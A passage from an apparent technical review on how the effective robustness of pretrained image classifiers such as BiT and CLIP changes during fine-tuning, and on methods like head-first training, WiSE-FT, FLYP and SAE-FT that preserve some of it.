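Zero-shot CLIP models lie well above the ImageNet line, but CLIP models with a classifier fitted to ImageNet's training data lie close to it. To study how effective robustness changes during fine-tuning, Andreassen and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained networks on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet and calculated ρ after every epoch. This gives a curve of ρ against ID accuracy for each network instead of a single point.

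### Measuring ρ after every epoch

Most of the networks are Big Transfer (BiT) models, a family of large ResNets. They come in three sizes, and each was pretrained on one of three datasets: ImageNet, ImageNet-21k (a larger version with about 21,000 classes) or JFT (an internal Google collection of 300 million images). The other six networks are ImageNet classifiers distributed with the PyTorch software library.

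| Networks | Pretraining data | Fine-tuning data | Shifted test sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, ResNet-18, ResNet-50, ResNet-152, VGG-11, Wide ResNet-50-2 | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1 |
| BiT, three sizes | ImageNet, ImageNet-21k or JFT | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1 |
| BiT, three sizes | JFT | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 |
| BiT, largest size | JFT | ImageNet | ObjectNet, ImageNet-R |

As controls, the team trained networks with the same architectures from random starting weights. They usually averaged five runs, but ran each BiT control only once because it took so much compute. According to the journal version of the paper, Andreassen and colleagues chose the six PyTorch networks by trying 27 and keeping the six that showed the widest range of ρ.

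For every pretrained network, ρ started near zero, rose to a peak and then fell, while accuracy on both test sets kept rising. The controls never rose significantly above the baseline models. On CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2, ρ was close to zero by the end of fine-tuning, although the largest JFT model still had a ρ of about +1 point on ImageNetV2. That model also kept a clearly positive ρ on ObjectNet and ImageNet-R, where its accuracy levelled off at around 60%. The team did not know why these two test sets differed from ImageNetV2.

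The learning rate, the loss function and the choice between training the whole network and training only its last layer made little difference to the pattern, although training the whole network gave higher final accuracy. *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025) also reports lower OOD accuracy from training only the last layer. Across six training domains, the highest OOD scores averaged 61% with this method and 73% with full fine-tuning. These scores are not corrected for ID accuracy, so the two methods could still have similar values of ρ.

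### How ρ falls while both accuracies rise

Between two checkpoints, the change in ρ is

Δρ = Δacc_OOD − Δβ,

where Δβ is the change in the OOD accuracy that the baseline predicts. So ρ falls whenever OOD accuracy rises by less than the baseline does. For a logit line with slope A, the baseline rises at a rate of

β′(x) = A · β(x)(1 − β(x)) / (x(1 − x)).

On the ImageNetV2 line, OOD accuracy rises by 0.8 points per point of ID accuracy at 40% ID accuracy, 1.2 at 80% and 1.5 at 90%. As a fine-tuned network's ID accuracy rises, it therefore needs a larger OOD gain for each additional point to keep the same ρ.

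The table applies that line to three invented checkpoints. The gap is ID accuracy minus expected OOD accuracy.

| Checkpoint | ImageNet (%) | ImageNetV2 (%) | Expected (%) | ρ (points) | Gap (points) | ρ as a share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 20 | 16.2 | 14.6 | +1.6 | 5.4 | 30% |
| Middle | 50 | 41.0 | 38.0 | +3.0 | 12.0 | 25% |
| Late | 80 | 69.9 | 68.8 | +1.1 | 11.2 | 10% |

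Accuracy on the shifted images rises by almost 29 points between the middle and late checkpoints, but the expected accuracy rises by almost 31, so ρ falls by about 2.

The gap in the last column is small at low accuracies, largest at about 64% on this line, and small again near 100%. As Andreassen and colleagues point out, ρ would therefore rise and fall even for a model that always closed the same share of the gap. When they plotted ρ as a share of the gap, the peak disappeared and the curves mostly fell throughout fine-tuning. The curved baseline thus explains part of the rise, but the decline remains after this correction.

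### What raises the peak

Larger networks generally reached higher peaks. The one exception among the three BiT sizes was the smallest model pretrained on ImageNet, which had a higher peak than both larger models with the same pretraining. The team could not tell whether this was a real effect or an accident of how that model was pretrained.

Peak effective robustness also rose with the amount of pretraining data. The team took medium-sized BiT models that another group had pretrained on random samples of JFT, from 1.28 million to 128 million images, and fine-tuned them on CIFAR-10. The peak was highest for the model pretrained on 32 million images, and larger samples didn't raise it further. All the models were pretrained for the same number of steps, which may explain the plateau.

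This need not conflict with the finding that training on more or fewer ImageNet pictures does not change ρ. That finding concerns models trained only on the task's own data, where more pictures move a model along the line. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) relies on it to rule out the size of CLIP's training set as the cause of its high ρ. Andreassen and colleagues, however, suggest that the amount of data affects ρ only when the data comes from a different distribution.

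The type of pretraining data matters too. For the two larger BiT sizes, pretraining on JFT gave the highest peaks on CIFAR-10.1, and pretraining on ImageNet gave the lowest. A more direct comparison uses two sets of BiT models, both pretrained on ImageNet-21k. One set was also trained on ordinary ImageNet before CIFAR-10, which lowered its peak by about 1 point.

The choice of fine-tuning examples also affected ρ. The team used a published difficulty score to select the 5,000 easiest and 5,000 hardest CIFAR-10 training images, with 500 from each class, and compared them with a random 5,000. A ResNet-18 trained on the hardest images had the highest ρ and the lowest ID accuracy. This was true with both pretrained and random starting weights, so a network can rise above the line without pretraining. Andreassen and colleagues suggest that the hard images may resemble those in CIFAR-10.1 or may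 be more varied. Each setting had only one run, so small differences are weak evidence.

A model whose effective robustness peaks higher during fine-tuning may not be more robust afterward. In *Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness after Fine-Tuning in Image Classification*, Hwang and Cheung (2024) fine-tuned models on one shifted dataset and tested them on several related ones. CLIP models pretrained on the largest collections, such as the two-billion-image LAION-2B, lost more robustness after fine-tuning on small datasets than CLIP models with less pretraining data, and ended up less robust in absolute terms. The supervised models in the study did not have this problem. These findings do not contradict the BiT results, because BiT models are also supervised, but the benefit of more pretraining data may not extend to fine-tuned CLIP models.

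### Predictions at the peak

To see what sets a model apart at its peak effective robustness, Andreassen and colleagues compared its ImageNet predictions with those of the baseline models. They measured dominance probability, the share of images that the less accurate of two models gets right and the more accurate one gets wrong. The largest JFT model at its peak and a zero-shot CLIP model both had higher dominance probabilities than the baseline models had with one another. By the end of fine-tuning, the JFT model's predictions were much more like those of the baseline models.

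A model that falls off the line must violate at least one of Mania and Sra's two conditions: low dominance probabilities and close test distributions. The robust models violated the first, while 99.8% of the comparisons used to check the second stayed within the limits. The journal version adds that ImageNetV2 was designed to resemble ImageNet, so the second condition might fail on other shifts.

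A model with a high dominance probability can still have a low ρ. CLIP with a classifier fitted to ImageNet had a slightly higher average dominance probability than the fully fine-tuned JFT model, but its ρ was about zero, compared with about +1 for the JFT model.

A high dominance probability can also come from random errors. The JFT model at its peak was less accurate on ImageNet than AlexNet, which scores 56.5%. A classifier that used an ordinary model with 80% accuracy for half the pictures and guessed on the rest would score about 40% on ImageNet and 34.4% on ImageNetV2, for a ρ of +4.7. Its dominance probability with AlexNet would be at least 0.12, higher than for any pair of models that Mania and Sra measured. Andreassen and colleagues describe such mixed classifiers and note that these classifiers cannot combine a high ρ with high ID accuracy. The randomly initialised controls passed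 through the same accuracies without a significant ρ, so low accuracy alone does not explain the peak. But a partly trained last layer on good features might behave somewhat like this mixture.

Every baseline model misclassified the same 4.8% of ImageNet test images, about 2,400 pictures. The effectively robust model with the best ID accuracy got 237 of them right, about 10%, and zero-shot CLIP got about 8%. Random guessing would get only 0.1%. The 237 pictures belong to 198 classes, with at most three from any class, and the team found no pattern among them. The team suggests that pretraining on broader data changes which pictures are hard for a model, so that some that are hard for ordinary models are easy for it.

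### Attempts to preserve ρ

Andreassen and colleagues tried several ways to keep ρ high while ID accuracy continued to rise. None worked.

**Replaying the pretraining data.** Networks often forget an earlier task when they learn a new one. To reduce this forgetting, the team mixed ImageNet batches into the CIFAR-10 training of a ResNet-18, using 1, 10 or 100 ImageNet batches per CIFAR-10 batch. Without replay, the network's ImageNet accuracy fell from 69% to 39% by the time its CIFAR-10 accuracy reached 92%. With replay, its ImageNet accuracy was still 63% at the end of fine-tuning, but its effective robustness (ρ) was no higher than without replay.

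Fine-tuning normally begins with a new last layer for the new classes. The team instead matched CIFAR-10's classes to ImageNet's so they could keep the pretrained last layer. This did not help, even combined with replay. They also tried penalising changes to the layer's weights. A small penalty did not improve ρ, and a large one stopped the network from reaching high ID accuracy.

Training only on hard images raises ρ but limits ID accuracy, so the team started with all of CIFAR-10 and gradually removed the easiest images until 1,000, 5,000 or 10,000 remained. The gradual removal had no apparent effect on ρ. Switching an accurate network to hard images raised its ρ but lowered its ID accuracy.

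The replay result suggests that forgetting the pretraining task is not the main cause of the decline. The BiT experiments also support this, because ρ fell even when the team trained only the last layer and kept the pretrained features fixed. In those runs, the decline must have come from how the last layer learned to use those features.

These experiments all used CIFAR-10.1, and most used a single ResNet-18, so they do not rule out keeping a high ρ through fine-tuning. The journal version mentions later work that retained some ρ by combining the weights of zero-shot and fine-tuned CLIP models.

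### Zero-shot and fine-tuned models on CIFAR-10.2

Miller and colleagues used CIFAR-10.2 to compare models before and after fine-tuning. For the zero-shot test, they gave enlarged CIFAR-10 pictures to ImageNet classifiers and considered only the scores for matching classes. For example, a high score for any of ImageNet's more than 100 dog breeds counted as "dog".

These classifiers had not trained on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-10.2, so their training did not favour one over the other. They lay above the usual line, on a separate line closer to equal accuracy on both test sets. After fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, ImageNet models had higher accuracy on both test sets but lay on the same line as models trained from scratch.

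Miller and colleagues infer that the usual accuracy drop has two causes. Training on CIFAR-10 teaches a model patterns that work better there than on CIFAR-10.2, which would explain why the zero-shot models lose less accuracy. But the zero-shot models still lose some, so the CIFAR-10.2 images are probably also harder for current methods, although people do about equally well on both sets.

Intermediate cases mostly fell between the usual line and the trend for zero-shot ImageNet models. Networks trained on ImageNet pictures of the ten CIFAR-10 classes were more accurate than the zero-shot ImageNet models but appeared to lie closer to the line. Zero-shot CLIP models were below the zero-shot ImageNet trend and only slightly above the line. CLIP models with a last layer fitted to CIFAR-10 also stayed above the line, particularly the version built on a vision transformer. On the satellite images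 of FMoW-WILDS, however, CLIP models with a fitted last layer were not clearly off the line. Miller and colleagues suggest that CLIP's web data contain far fewer pictures relevant to that task.

So training on the task's own data does not always remove all of ρ. The ImageNet-pretrained models on iWildCam are another exception, because they lay on a higher line than models trained from scratch even after full fine-tuning.

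### Why the loss differs between shifts

In *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024) propose an explanation for these differences. They fitted a baseline to 78 models trained from scratch on ImageNet and compared it with 55 models pretrained on other data and fine-tuned on ImageNet. The highest ρ on ImageNetV2 was only 1.80 points, even though the largest model had a billion parameters and was pretrained on two billion image-text pairs. On ImageNet-Sketch, some of the same models were far above the baseline.

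The team argues that pretraining helps a model extrapolate to kinds of input missing from the fine-tuning data, but does not correct biases within that data. A simple linear classifier shows why. Suppose that gradient descent adjusts its weights w to minimise the logistic loss

L(w) = Σ log(1 + e^(−y w·x)),

where x is an input and y is its label, +1 or −1. The argument has three steps:

1. The gradient is a weighted sum of the training inputs. If those inputs all lie in a subspace W, every update to the weights also lies in W.
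2. The part of the starting weights perpendicular to W therefore never changes. If every training photograph shows a daytime scene, for example, a feature that is zero in daylight keeps its starting weight.
3. If the loss has a minimum and the learning rate is suitable, training converges to ŵ = w* + w⊥. Here w* lies in W and depends only on the training data, while w⊥ is the unchanged part of the starting weights.

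For a test input within W, w⊥ contributes nothing, so pretrained and random starting weights give the same predictions. The starting weights can affect predictions for inputs outside W, such as night-time photographs. The result assumes that training has converged. Before then, the starting weights can also affect predictions within W, so a pretrained model could have a temporary advantage even on a shift like ImageNetV2.

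Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested the idea on real networks with four artificial shifts of ImageNet. They call a shift in-support if all its images could plausibly have come from the original data, and out-of-support if some could not.

| Change between training and shifted images | Type | ρ of pretrained models |
|---|---|---|
| A colour tint matches the class in training but not under the shift | In-support | Close to zero |
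| The classes appear in different proportions | In-support | Close to zero |
| The shifted images have a random tint absent from training | Out-of-support | Clearly positive |
| The shifted images are upside down | Out-of-support | Clearly positive |

The pattern held for two pretrained models and three ways of fine-tuning them. Strengthening or weakening the biases did not change the result for the in-support shifts.

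Natural shifts usually mix the two types, so the team trained a classifier to tell ImageNet pictures from shifted ones and used it to split each shifted test set. On ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R, pretrained models had a much higher ρ on the out-of-support images, the ones that looked unlike ImageNet. On ImageNetV2, they had little ρ on either part. The ImageNetV2 result is weaker support for the theory, which allows some benefit on out-of-support images. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest that ImageNetV2 is so similar to ImageNet that poor extrapolation matters little, and that its images may just be harder.

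The explanation fits the results of Andreassen and colleagues fairly well. Their largest JFT model lost most of its ρ on ImageNetV2 but kept some on ImageNet-R and ObjectNet. Cohen-Wang and colleagues could not split ObjectNet because fewer than 50 of its images looked as if they could have come from ImageNet, so nearly all of it would require extrapolation. But the theorem does not apply directly to the JFT model, because its last layer was new and pretraining helped through the features instead of the starting weights.

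An experiment on classifying hair colour shows how biased fine-tuning data can limit a pretrained model. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, 24% of the women but only 2% of the men are blond, so a classifier can use gender as a shortcut. Robustness here means accuracy on the worst-scoring combination of gender and hair colour. A CLIP model fine-tuned on all of CelebA had very little ρ. The same model fine-tuned on just 64 images of women, half of them copies edited to change the hair colour, had both high accuracy and high ρ. Networks trained from scratch on the edited images also had high ρ, but they needed far more images to reach similar accuracy. The larger dataset's bias had prevented robustness, and more pretraining would not necessarily have fixed that.

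### A rival reading of the decline

Andreassen and colleagues describe a robust model gradually losing its robustness during fine-tuning. The same curves could instead reflect a change in what the x-axis measures. When a JFT model begins fine-tuning on ImageNet, ImageNet's test set is not yet in-distribution for it in the usual sense, so its ImageNet accuracy may understate its general ability. That would make the expected OOD accuracy too low and ρ too high. As fine-tuning continues, ImageNet accuracy rises to reflect that ability and ρ falls, though the model may be no worse at handling unfamiliar images.

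*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* reports that high effective robustness seems to come from minimising a model's access to training data from the test distribution, which fits this reading. The zero-shot results on CIFAR-10.2 also fit, as does the decline seen in BiT models whose features never changed.

The two-test-set method of Shi and colleagues gives a rough check. The table compares their zero-shot CLIP models with those fine-tuned on ImageNet, with ρ averaged over four shifted ImageNet test sets.

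| Pretraining data | Stage | ρ, ImageNet accuracy only | ρ, both ID accuracies |
|---|---|---|---|
| YFCC | Zero-shot | +2.59 | +0.77 |
| YFCC | Fine-tuned | −0.99 | −0.25 |
| LAION | Zero-shot | +5.96 | 0.00 |
| LAION | Fine-tuned | −1.29 | +2.01 |

When the baseline uses only ImageNet accuracy, ρ is 3.6 points lower after fine-tuning for the YFCC models and 7.3 points lower for the LAION models. When the baseline uses both accuracies, ρ is only 1.0 point lower for YFCC and 2.0 points higher for LAION. Most of the apparent loss therefore depends on using ImageNet as the only ID test set. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the zero-shot models were among those used to fit the plane and the fine-tuned models were not.

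Some evidence is harder to explain this way. The extra ImageNet stage lowered the peak on CIFAR-10.1 by about a point, although neither test set in that comparison came from ImageNet. That looks more like a real loss of something useful from the broader pretraining. Some ρ also remains on ObjectNet and ImageNet-R, so training on the ID data does not remove every advantage. But the pretraining data may contain similar pictures, and Shi and colleagues note that such test sets may be less out-of-distribution for models pretrained on very large collections.

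A better test would measure the same model's accuracy on both held-out pretraining data and the new task throughout fine-tuning. Outside researchers cannot do this for the BiT-JFT models because JFT is private, but they could do it for CLIP models trained on public datasets.

For someone choosing a checkpoint, OOD accuracy matters more than which reading is correct. In the experiments of Andreassen and colleagues, OOD accuracy was still rising as ρ fell, so stopping when ρ peaked would have given a less accurate classifier on both test sets. By contrast, the CLIP models' average accuracy on shifted images fell slightly after OpenAI fitted a classifier to ImageNet, and no change to the x-axis can remove that drop.

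## Fine-tuning methods that keep some effective robustness

Andreassen and colleagues found no way to keep effective robustness (ρ) high while ID accuracy rose, but most of their attempts used one small ResNet. Later methods, mainly for CLIP, have kept part of this robustness. Most of these methods limit how far fine-tuning moves a model from its pretrained state.

### Training the head first

Fine-tuning usually starts with a new last layer, or head, whose weights are random or zero, and trains all the layers together. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues argue in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (2022) that this damages good features, because the features change to suit a head that is still wrong.

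The team proves this for a regression task with a two-layer linear model, f(x) = v·(Bx), where the matrix B computes the features and the head v weights them. As in the linear classifier of Cohen-Wang and colleagues, training changes B only in directions that occur in the training inputs. In the two-layer model, however, training also changes the head, which weights both the altered and the unaltered features.

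As a small example of the problem, suppose the correct answer is x₁ + x₂, but x₂ is zero in all the fine-tuning data. The model predicts v(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂), and pretraining has already found the ideal feature, b₁ = b₂ = 1. Fine-tuning brings v·b₁ to 1 and never changes b₂. With very small training steps, v² − b₁² also stays constant, which determines where training ends.

| Starting head | Final v | Final b₁ | Weight on x₁ (correct: 1) | Weight on x₂ (correct: 1) |
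|---|---|---|---|---|
| New, v = 0 | 0.79 | 1.27 | 1 | 0.79 |
| New, v = 2 | 1.82 | 0.55 | 1 | 1.82 |
| Trained first, v = 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

All three models fit the training data perfectly. In the first row, b₁ has grown by 27%, so v needs to reach only 0.79, which is too little for x₂. Since v never passes through 1 on the way, stopping earlier would not have helped.

The general theorem gives a lower limit on the OOD error at every moment of fine-tuning:

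√L_OOD ≥ √σ · [(cos θ/√k) · min(φ, φ²/‖w*‖)/(1 + ‖w*‖)² − ε]

L_OOD is the mean squared error on shifted data, k is the number of features and w* holds the correct weights. σ measures how much the shifted inputs vary in their least varied direction, and θ is the largest angle between the pretrained features and the directions missing from the training data. The two most important quantities are φ, which measures how far the starting head is from the best one, and ε, the error in the pretrained features. A better starting head lowers the bound. If the features are poor, the bound becomes negative and guarantees nothing.

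The remedy is to first train the head alone, with the features fixed, and then train the whole network. Kumar and colleagues prove that this keeps the OOD error at zero when the pretrained features are perfect. They also tested it on real networks with six ID datasets and ten shifted ones. The table gives the averages, followed by the results for CLIP ViT-B/16 (a mid-sized CLIP model) fine-tuned on ImageNet. *Masked Images Are Counterfactual Samples for Robust Fine-tuning* (2023) lists the individual ImageNet results for head-first training.

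| Method | ID average (%) | OOD average (%) | ImageNet (%) | ImageNetV2 (%) | ImageNet-R (%) | ImageNet-A (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning, new head | 85.1 | 59.3 | 81.7 | 71.5 | 52.4 | 27.8 |
| Head only | 82.9 | 66.2 | 79.7 | 69.7 | 70.6 | 45.7 |
| Head first, then everything | 85.7 | 68.9 | 81.7 | 71.6 | 72.9 | 49.1 |

Head-first training raises ImageNet-R accuracy by 20.5 points without changing ImageNet accuracy, so the gain is almost entirely effective robustness. On ImageNetV2, accuracy rises by only 0.1 points. This fits the theory, which predicts damage mainly when the shifted data contain directions absent from the training data.

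Two further experiments support the explanation. When the team chose the stopping point using the OOD test data, full fine-tuning still averaged only 61.3%, against 67.1% for training the head alone. When they started from a model with worse features, full fine-tuning was more accurate than training the head alone on both ID and OOD data. A direct measurement of how far the features moved is less convincing. On a set of animal pictures, fine-tuning moved the features of ID images by an average of 0.0188 and those of OOD images by 0.0167, a difference of only about 13%. Head-first training cut both to about 0.001, which clearly shows that it preserves features, but the measurement is weaker evidence that uneven movement causes the harm.

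Distortion also cannot explain every loss of ρ, since Andreassen and colleagues saw ρ fall in networks whose features never changed. *Fine-Tuning without Distortion*, a talk abstract, extends the distortion argument to methods that train only selected parts of a model, such as prefix tuning. Awadalla and colleagues' question-answering results give this little support, because prefix tuning and similar methods had about the same ρ as full fine-tuning.

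### Averaging the weights before and after fine-tuning

Zero-shot CLIP doesn't need a randomly initialized head because it can build its head from the class names. Fine-tuning from that head can still lower OOD accuracy, and ID accuracy is a poor indicator of the drop. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, compared learning rates of 3 × 10⁻⁵ and 3 × 10⁻⁶. ImageNet accuracy differed by 0.3 points, but accuracy on shifted data differed by as much as 8 points.

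Their method, WiSE-FT, has two steps:

1. Fine-tune the zero-shot model in the ordinary way and keep both sets of weights.
2. Average each weight with its counterpart: θ_α = (1 − α)θ_zero-shot + αθ_fine-tuned.

The result is the zero-shot model at α = 0 and the fine-tuned model at α = 1. The average is a single network, so running it takes no more compute than running either model. The table shows the results for CLIP ViT-B/16 with every layer fine-tuned. The last column uses the ImageNetV2 line from Andreassen and colleagues.

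| α | ImageNet (%) | ImageNetV2 (%) | ImageNet-R (%) | Average of five shifted sets (%) | ρ on ImageNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68.3 | 61.9 | 77.6 | 58.1 | +6.5 |
| 0.25 | 77.8 | 69.9 | 80.1 | 63.0 | +3.8 |
| 0.5 | 81.7 | 72.8 | 78.7 | 63.0 | +1.9 |
| 0.75 | 82.6 | 73.1 | 73.9 | 59.8 | +1.0 |
| 1 | 81.3 | 70.9 | 65.6 | 53.8 | +0.5 |

Every accuracy column peaks at an intermediate α, but ρ decreases throughout the range from α = 0 to α = 1. Choosing α to maximise ρ on ImageNetV2 would therefore select the zero-shot model, which is 13 points less accurate on ImageNet than the model at α = 0.5.

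The reason for the higher accuracies is easiest to see when fine-tuning changes only the head, because averaging the weights is then the same as averaging the two models' scores for each class. Suppose there are two classes. On a sketch, the zero-shot model scores the right class 2 points above the wrong one, and the fine-tuned model scores it 1 point below. On a photograph, the fine-tuned model scores the right class 2 points above the wrong one, and the zero-shot model scores it 1 point below. Each model classifies one picture correctly, but averaging their scores puts the right class half a point ahead on both.

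This works only if the models make different mistakes and tend to be more confident when they are right. Wortsman and colleagues found signs of both. The two models' predictions differed considerably, and the zero-shot model had larger score margins on shifted data, while the fine-tuned model had larger margins on ImageNet. When the two disagreed, the average matched the zero-shot model's prediction more often on every shifted set except ImageNetV2.

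When fine-tuning changes all the layers, averaging weights is no longer the same as averaging scores. Averaging the weights of two networks trained from separate random starts usually produces a network that does no better than chance. Averaging the zero-shot and fine-tuned weights probably works because fine-tuning started from the zero-shot weights and stayed in a region where models on the straight line between the two have low error.

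A classifier that picked one of the two models at random for each picture would average 74.8% on ImageNet, far below the 81.7% that WiSE-FT reaches at α = 0.5. WiSE-FT is therefore not just a random mixture of this kind, which can produce a positive ρ by itself. It is still unexplained why weights midway between the two models perform better than either model's own weights. One conjecture is that averaging brings the weights closer to the centre of the low-error region.

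The method also worked on a larger CLIP model, ViT-L/14. At α = 0.5, average accuracy on the five shifted sets was 76.9%, up from 68.6% after ordinary fine-tuning, and ImageNet accuracy was 86.8%, up from 86.2%. On six other shifts, including new wildlife cameras and video frames, performance under shift rose by 1.7 to 23.2 points, while in-distribution performance fell by at most 0.3 points.

### Lost ρ and lost accuracy in one model

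*The Geometry of Robustness* (Chopra, Halbe and colleagues, 2026) gives accuracies for CLIP ViT-B/16 before and after several kinds of fine-tuning, but does not report effective robustness. We calculated the values of ρ below using the coefficients of Andreassen and colleagues, which come from an older collection of models.

| Model | ImageNet (%) | ImageNetV2 (%) | Expected on ImageNetV2 (%) | ρ (points) | ImageNet-R (%) |
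|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 68.35 | 61.90 | 55.5 | +6.4 | 77.6 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 81.30 | 70.60 | 70.4 | +0.2 | 65.6 |
| WiSE-FT | 82.50 | 73.10 | 71.9 | +1.2 | 75.1 |

WiSE-FT keeps less than a fifth of the zero-shot model's ρ on ImageNetV2. It is 2.5 points more accurate on ImageNetV2 than plain fine-tuning, but about 1.5 of those points come from its higher ImageNet accuracy. Its ρ of +1.2 is only just outside the range of the standard models in Taori and colleagues' testbed. Refitting the line on newer models could change ρ for all three models, but it would probably change the values for WiSE-FT and plain fine-tuning by similar amounts because their ImageNet accuracies are close.

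Plain fine-tuning raises accuracy on ImageNetV2 by 8.7 points, but ρ falls by 6.2 because the expected accuracy rises by 14.9. On ImageNet-R, accuracy itself falls by 12 points, from 77.6% to 65.6%, and this drop does not depend on the baseline. WiSE-FT recovers 9.5 of those points, which leaves it 2.5 points below the zero-shot model. A smaller α might avoid this loss. The WiSE-FT accuracies in the table are close to those Wortsman and colleagues obtained at α = 0.7, and their model was more accurate than zero-shot CLIP on ImageNet-R at α = 0.25.

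### FLYP and SAE-FT

Other methods change the fine-tuning itself. FLYP ("finetune like you pretrain") keeps CLIP's original training objective. It turns each label into a caption, such as "a photo of a goldfish", and trains both the image and text parts to match pictures with the right captions. In the comparison by Chopra and colleagues, FLYP scored 82.6% on ImageNet and 73.0% on ImageNetV2, which gives a ρ of +0.9 measured against the same line. It scored 71.4% on ImageNet-R, higher than plain fine-tuning but lower than WiSE-FT.

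Morelli, Uselis and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*, propose SAE-FT, which restricts the features that a model can use after fine-tuning. It works as follows:

1. Train a sparse autoencoder on the zero-shot model's image representations. This small network rewrites each representation as a combination of a few entries from a learned dictionary. For CLIP ViT-B/16, it uses 16 of 2,048 entries for each picture.
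2. Freeze the autoencoder and fine-tune CLIP's image part and head.
3. For each training picture, add the following penalty to the usual loss:

λ₁‖Δr − WΔs‖² + λ₂ · (1/p) · Σ(1 − mₖ)|sₖ|

Δr is the change in the picture's representation since fine-tuning began, and Δs is the change in the strengths of its dictionary features. W is the dictionary and p is its size. The first term discourages changes that the dictionary cannot express. In the second, sₖ is the current strength of feature k, and mₖ is 1 if the zero-shot model already used that feature for the picture and 0 otherwise. The second term therefore penalizes adding new features but not strengthening or weakening existing ones. In one example, zero-shot CLIP mistook a pirate ship for a schooner. SAE-FT corrected the answer by making the "pirate ship" feature stronger than the "schooner" feature, which remained active.

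The next table compares SAE-FT with a simpler penalty, λ‖Δr‖², which discourages any change in the representation. The last column gives the fraction of dictionary features the model shares with zero-shot CLIP. Morelli and colleagues took the accuracies for plain fine-tuning and WiSE-FT from earlier papers, so those two rows combine results from different copies of the model.

| Method | ImageNet (%) | ImageNetV2 (%) | ImageNet-R (%) | Average of four shifted sets (%) | Shared features |
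|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 68.3 | 61.9 | 77.7 | 59.5 | 100% |
| Plain fine-tuning | 81.3 | 71.7 | 71.3 | 59.1 | 19% |
| WiSE-FT | 81.7 | 72.8 | 78.7 | 64.4 | 43% |
| Simple penalty | 82.8 | 73.9 | 78.6 | 64.5 | 67% |
| SAE-FT | 82.9 | 73.9 | 78.5 | 64.6 | 78% |

The average is only 0.1 points higher with the autoencoder than with the simple penalty, so most of the benefit comes from keeping the representations close to the original ones. Morelli and colleagues call the gain marginal and stress that their method makes fine-tuning easier to control and interpret. The number of shared features doesn't seem to matter much for accuracy either, since SAE-FT has almost twice as many as WiSE-FT but nearly the same average. On the ImageNetV2 line, SAE-FT has a ρ of +1.5 and WiSE-FT +1.9, even though SAE-FT is more accurate on both test sets.

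On iWildCam, the wildlife-camera task, the methods differ more. Zero-shot CLIP has an ID score of only 8.7 (macro F1) there, so keeping the fine-tuned model close to it could hurt performance. SAE-FT had an OOD score of 38.1, compared with 34.7 for the simple penalty and 35.6 for plain fine-tuning. WiSE-FT at α = 0.5 scored only 30.8 OOD, and its ID score was also well below plain fine-tuning's. Wortsman and colleagues had found an OOD gain of 6.2 on the same task with a larger CLIP model, so α = 0.5 is not a safe choice for every model.

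Results for plain fine-tuning also vary widely between papers. For CLIP ViT-B/16 on ImageNet-R, Kumar and colleagues report 52.4%, Chopra and colleagues 65.6%, and Morelli and colleagues 71.3%, although all three models score between 81.3% and 81.7% on ImageNet. Kumar and colleagues used a new head, which probably explains part of the difference. A new method that scores 75% on ImageNet-R could have a relative robustness τ between about +4 and +23 points, depending on which of these models it is compared with.

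### Choosing α on the test data

Wortsman and colleagues report some results for an "optimal α", which they chose separately for each test set. For CLIP ViT-B/16, the best accuracy is 82.6% on ImageNet, at an α of 0.65 to 0.75, and 80.1% on ImageNet-R, at an α of 0.2 to 0.3, so no single model achieves both. Choosing α this way also requires labelled images from the shifted distribution, which a developer would not normally have before deployment.

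Choosing α separately for each test set raises accuracy by 1.4 points on ImageNet-R and 2.4 on ImageNet-A compared with a fixed α of 0.5. These gains are larger than many published values of ρ. A single α chosen for the average of the five shifted sets gains only 0.5 points. Wortsman and colleagues recommend α = 0.5 when nothing is known about the shift. Their results for that value are fairer to compare with other methods, although the recommendation rests partly on the same test sets.

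α can instead be chosen by ID accuracy. *Benchmarking Low-Shot Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2023) did this for CLIP on Camelyon17, the tumour-detection task, by trying α = 0, 0.5 and 1 and keeping the value with the best ID validation accuracy. This uses no OOD data, but it can favour too large an α. In the ImageNet results for CLIP ViT-B/16, the values with the best ID accuracy have an average OOD accuracy of 59.8% to 61.4%, compared with 63.0% at α = 0.5.

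SAE-FT requires the same choice for its penalty strength. Of the strengths that Morelli and colleagues tested, the weakest gave the best ImageNet accuracy (83.2%) and an OOD average of 64.3%. If they had chosen by ImageNet accuracy alone, SAE-FT would have scored slightly below WiSE-FT on the shifted sets instead of slightly above it.

### Pretraining data and the robustness that remains

The pretraining data also affect how much robustness remains. Ramanujan and colleagues (2023), in *On the Connection between Pre-training Data Diversity and Fine-tuning Robustness*, varied the amount, classes, image diversity and source of the pretraining data, then fine-tuned the models, mainly on iWildCam. The amount of data affected ρ most after fine-tuning, and the other factors had little effect. For example, using a quarter as many ImageNet classes with four times as many images in each did not change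 robustness.

On the ImageNet-RIB benchmark, Hwang and Cheung found the largest losses for CLIP models with the most pretraining data. This result is compatible with the higher peaks that Andreassen and colleagues saw with more data, but it seems harder to reconcile with the results of Ramanujan and colleagues, which also describe models after fine-tuning. One difference is that ImageNet-RIB compares accuracy on related datasets, not ρ.

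Another explanation may be what the pretrained model could already do. Zero-shot CLIP performs so poorly on iWildCam that it has little ability to lose in fine-tuning, and pretraining can help mainly by supplying useful features. On variants of ImageNet, zero-shot CLIP is already good, so a small and narrow training set can do more harm. No experiment has yet tested this explanation directly. A test would need to vary both the pretraining data and the fine-tuning task, and to tune the learning rate for each model, because the learning rate strongly affected OOD accuracy in the work of Wortsman and colleagues.

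### Natural shifts and adversarial attacks

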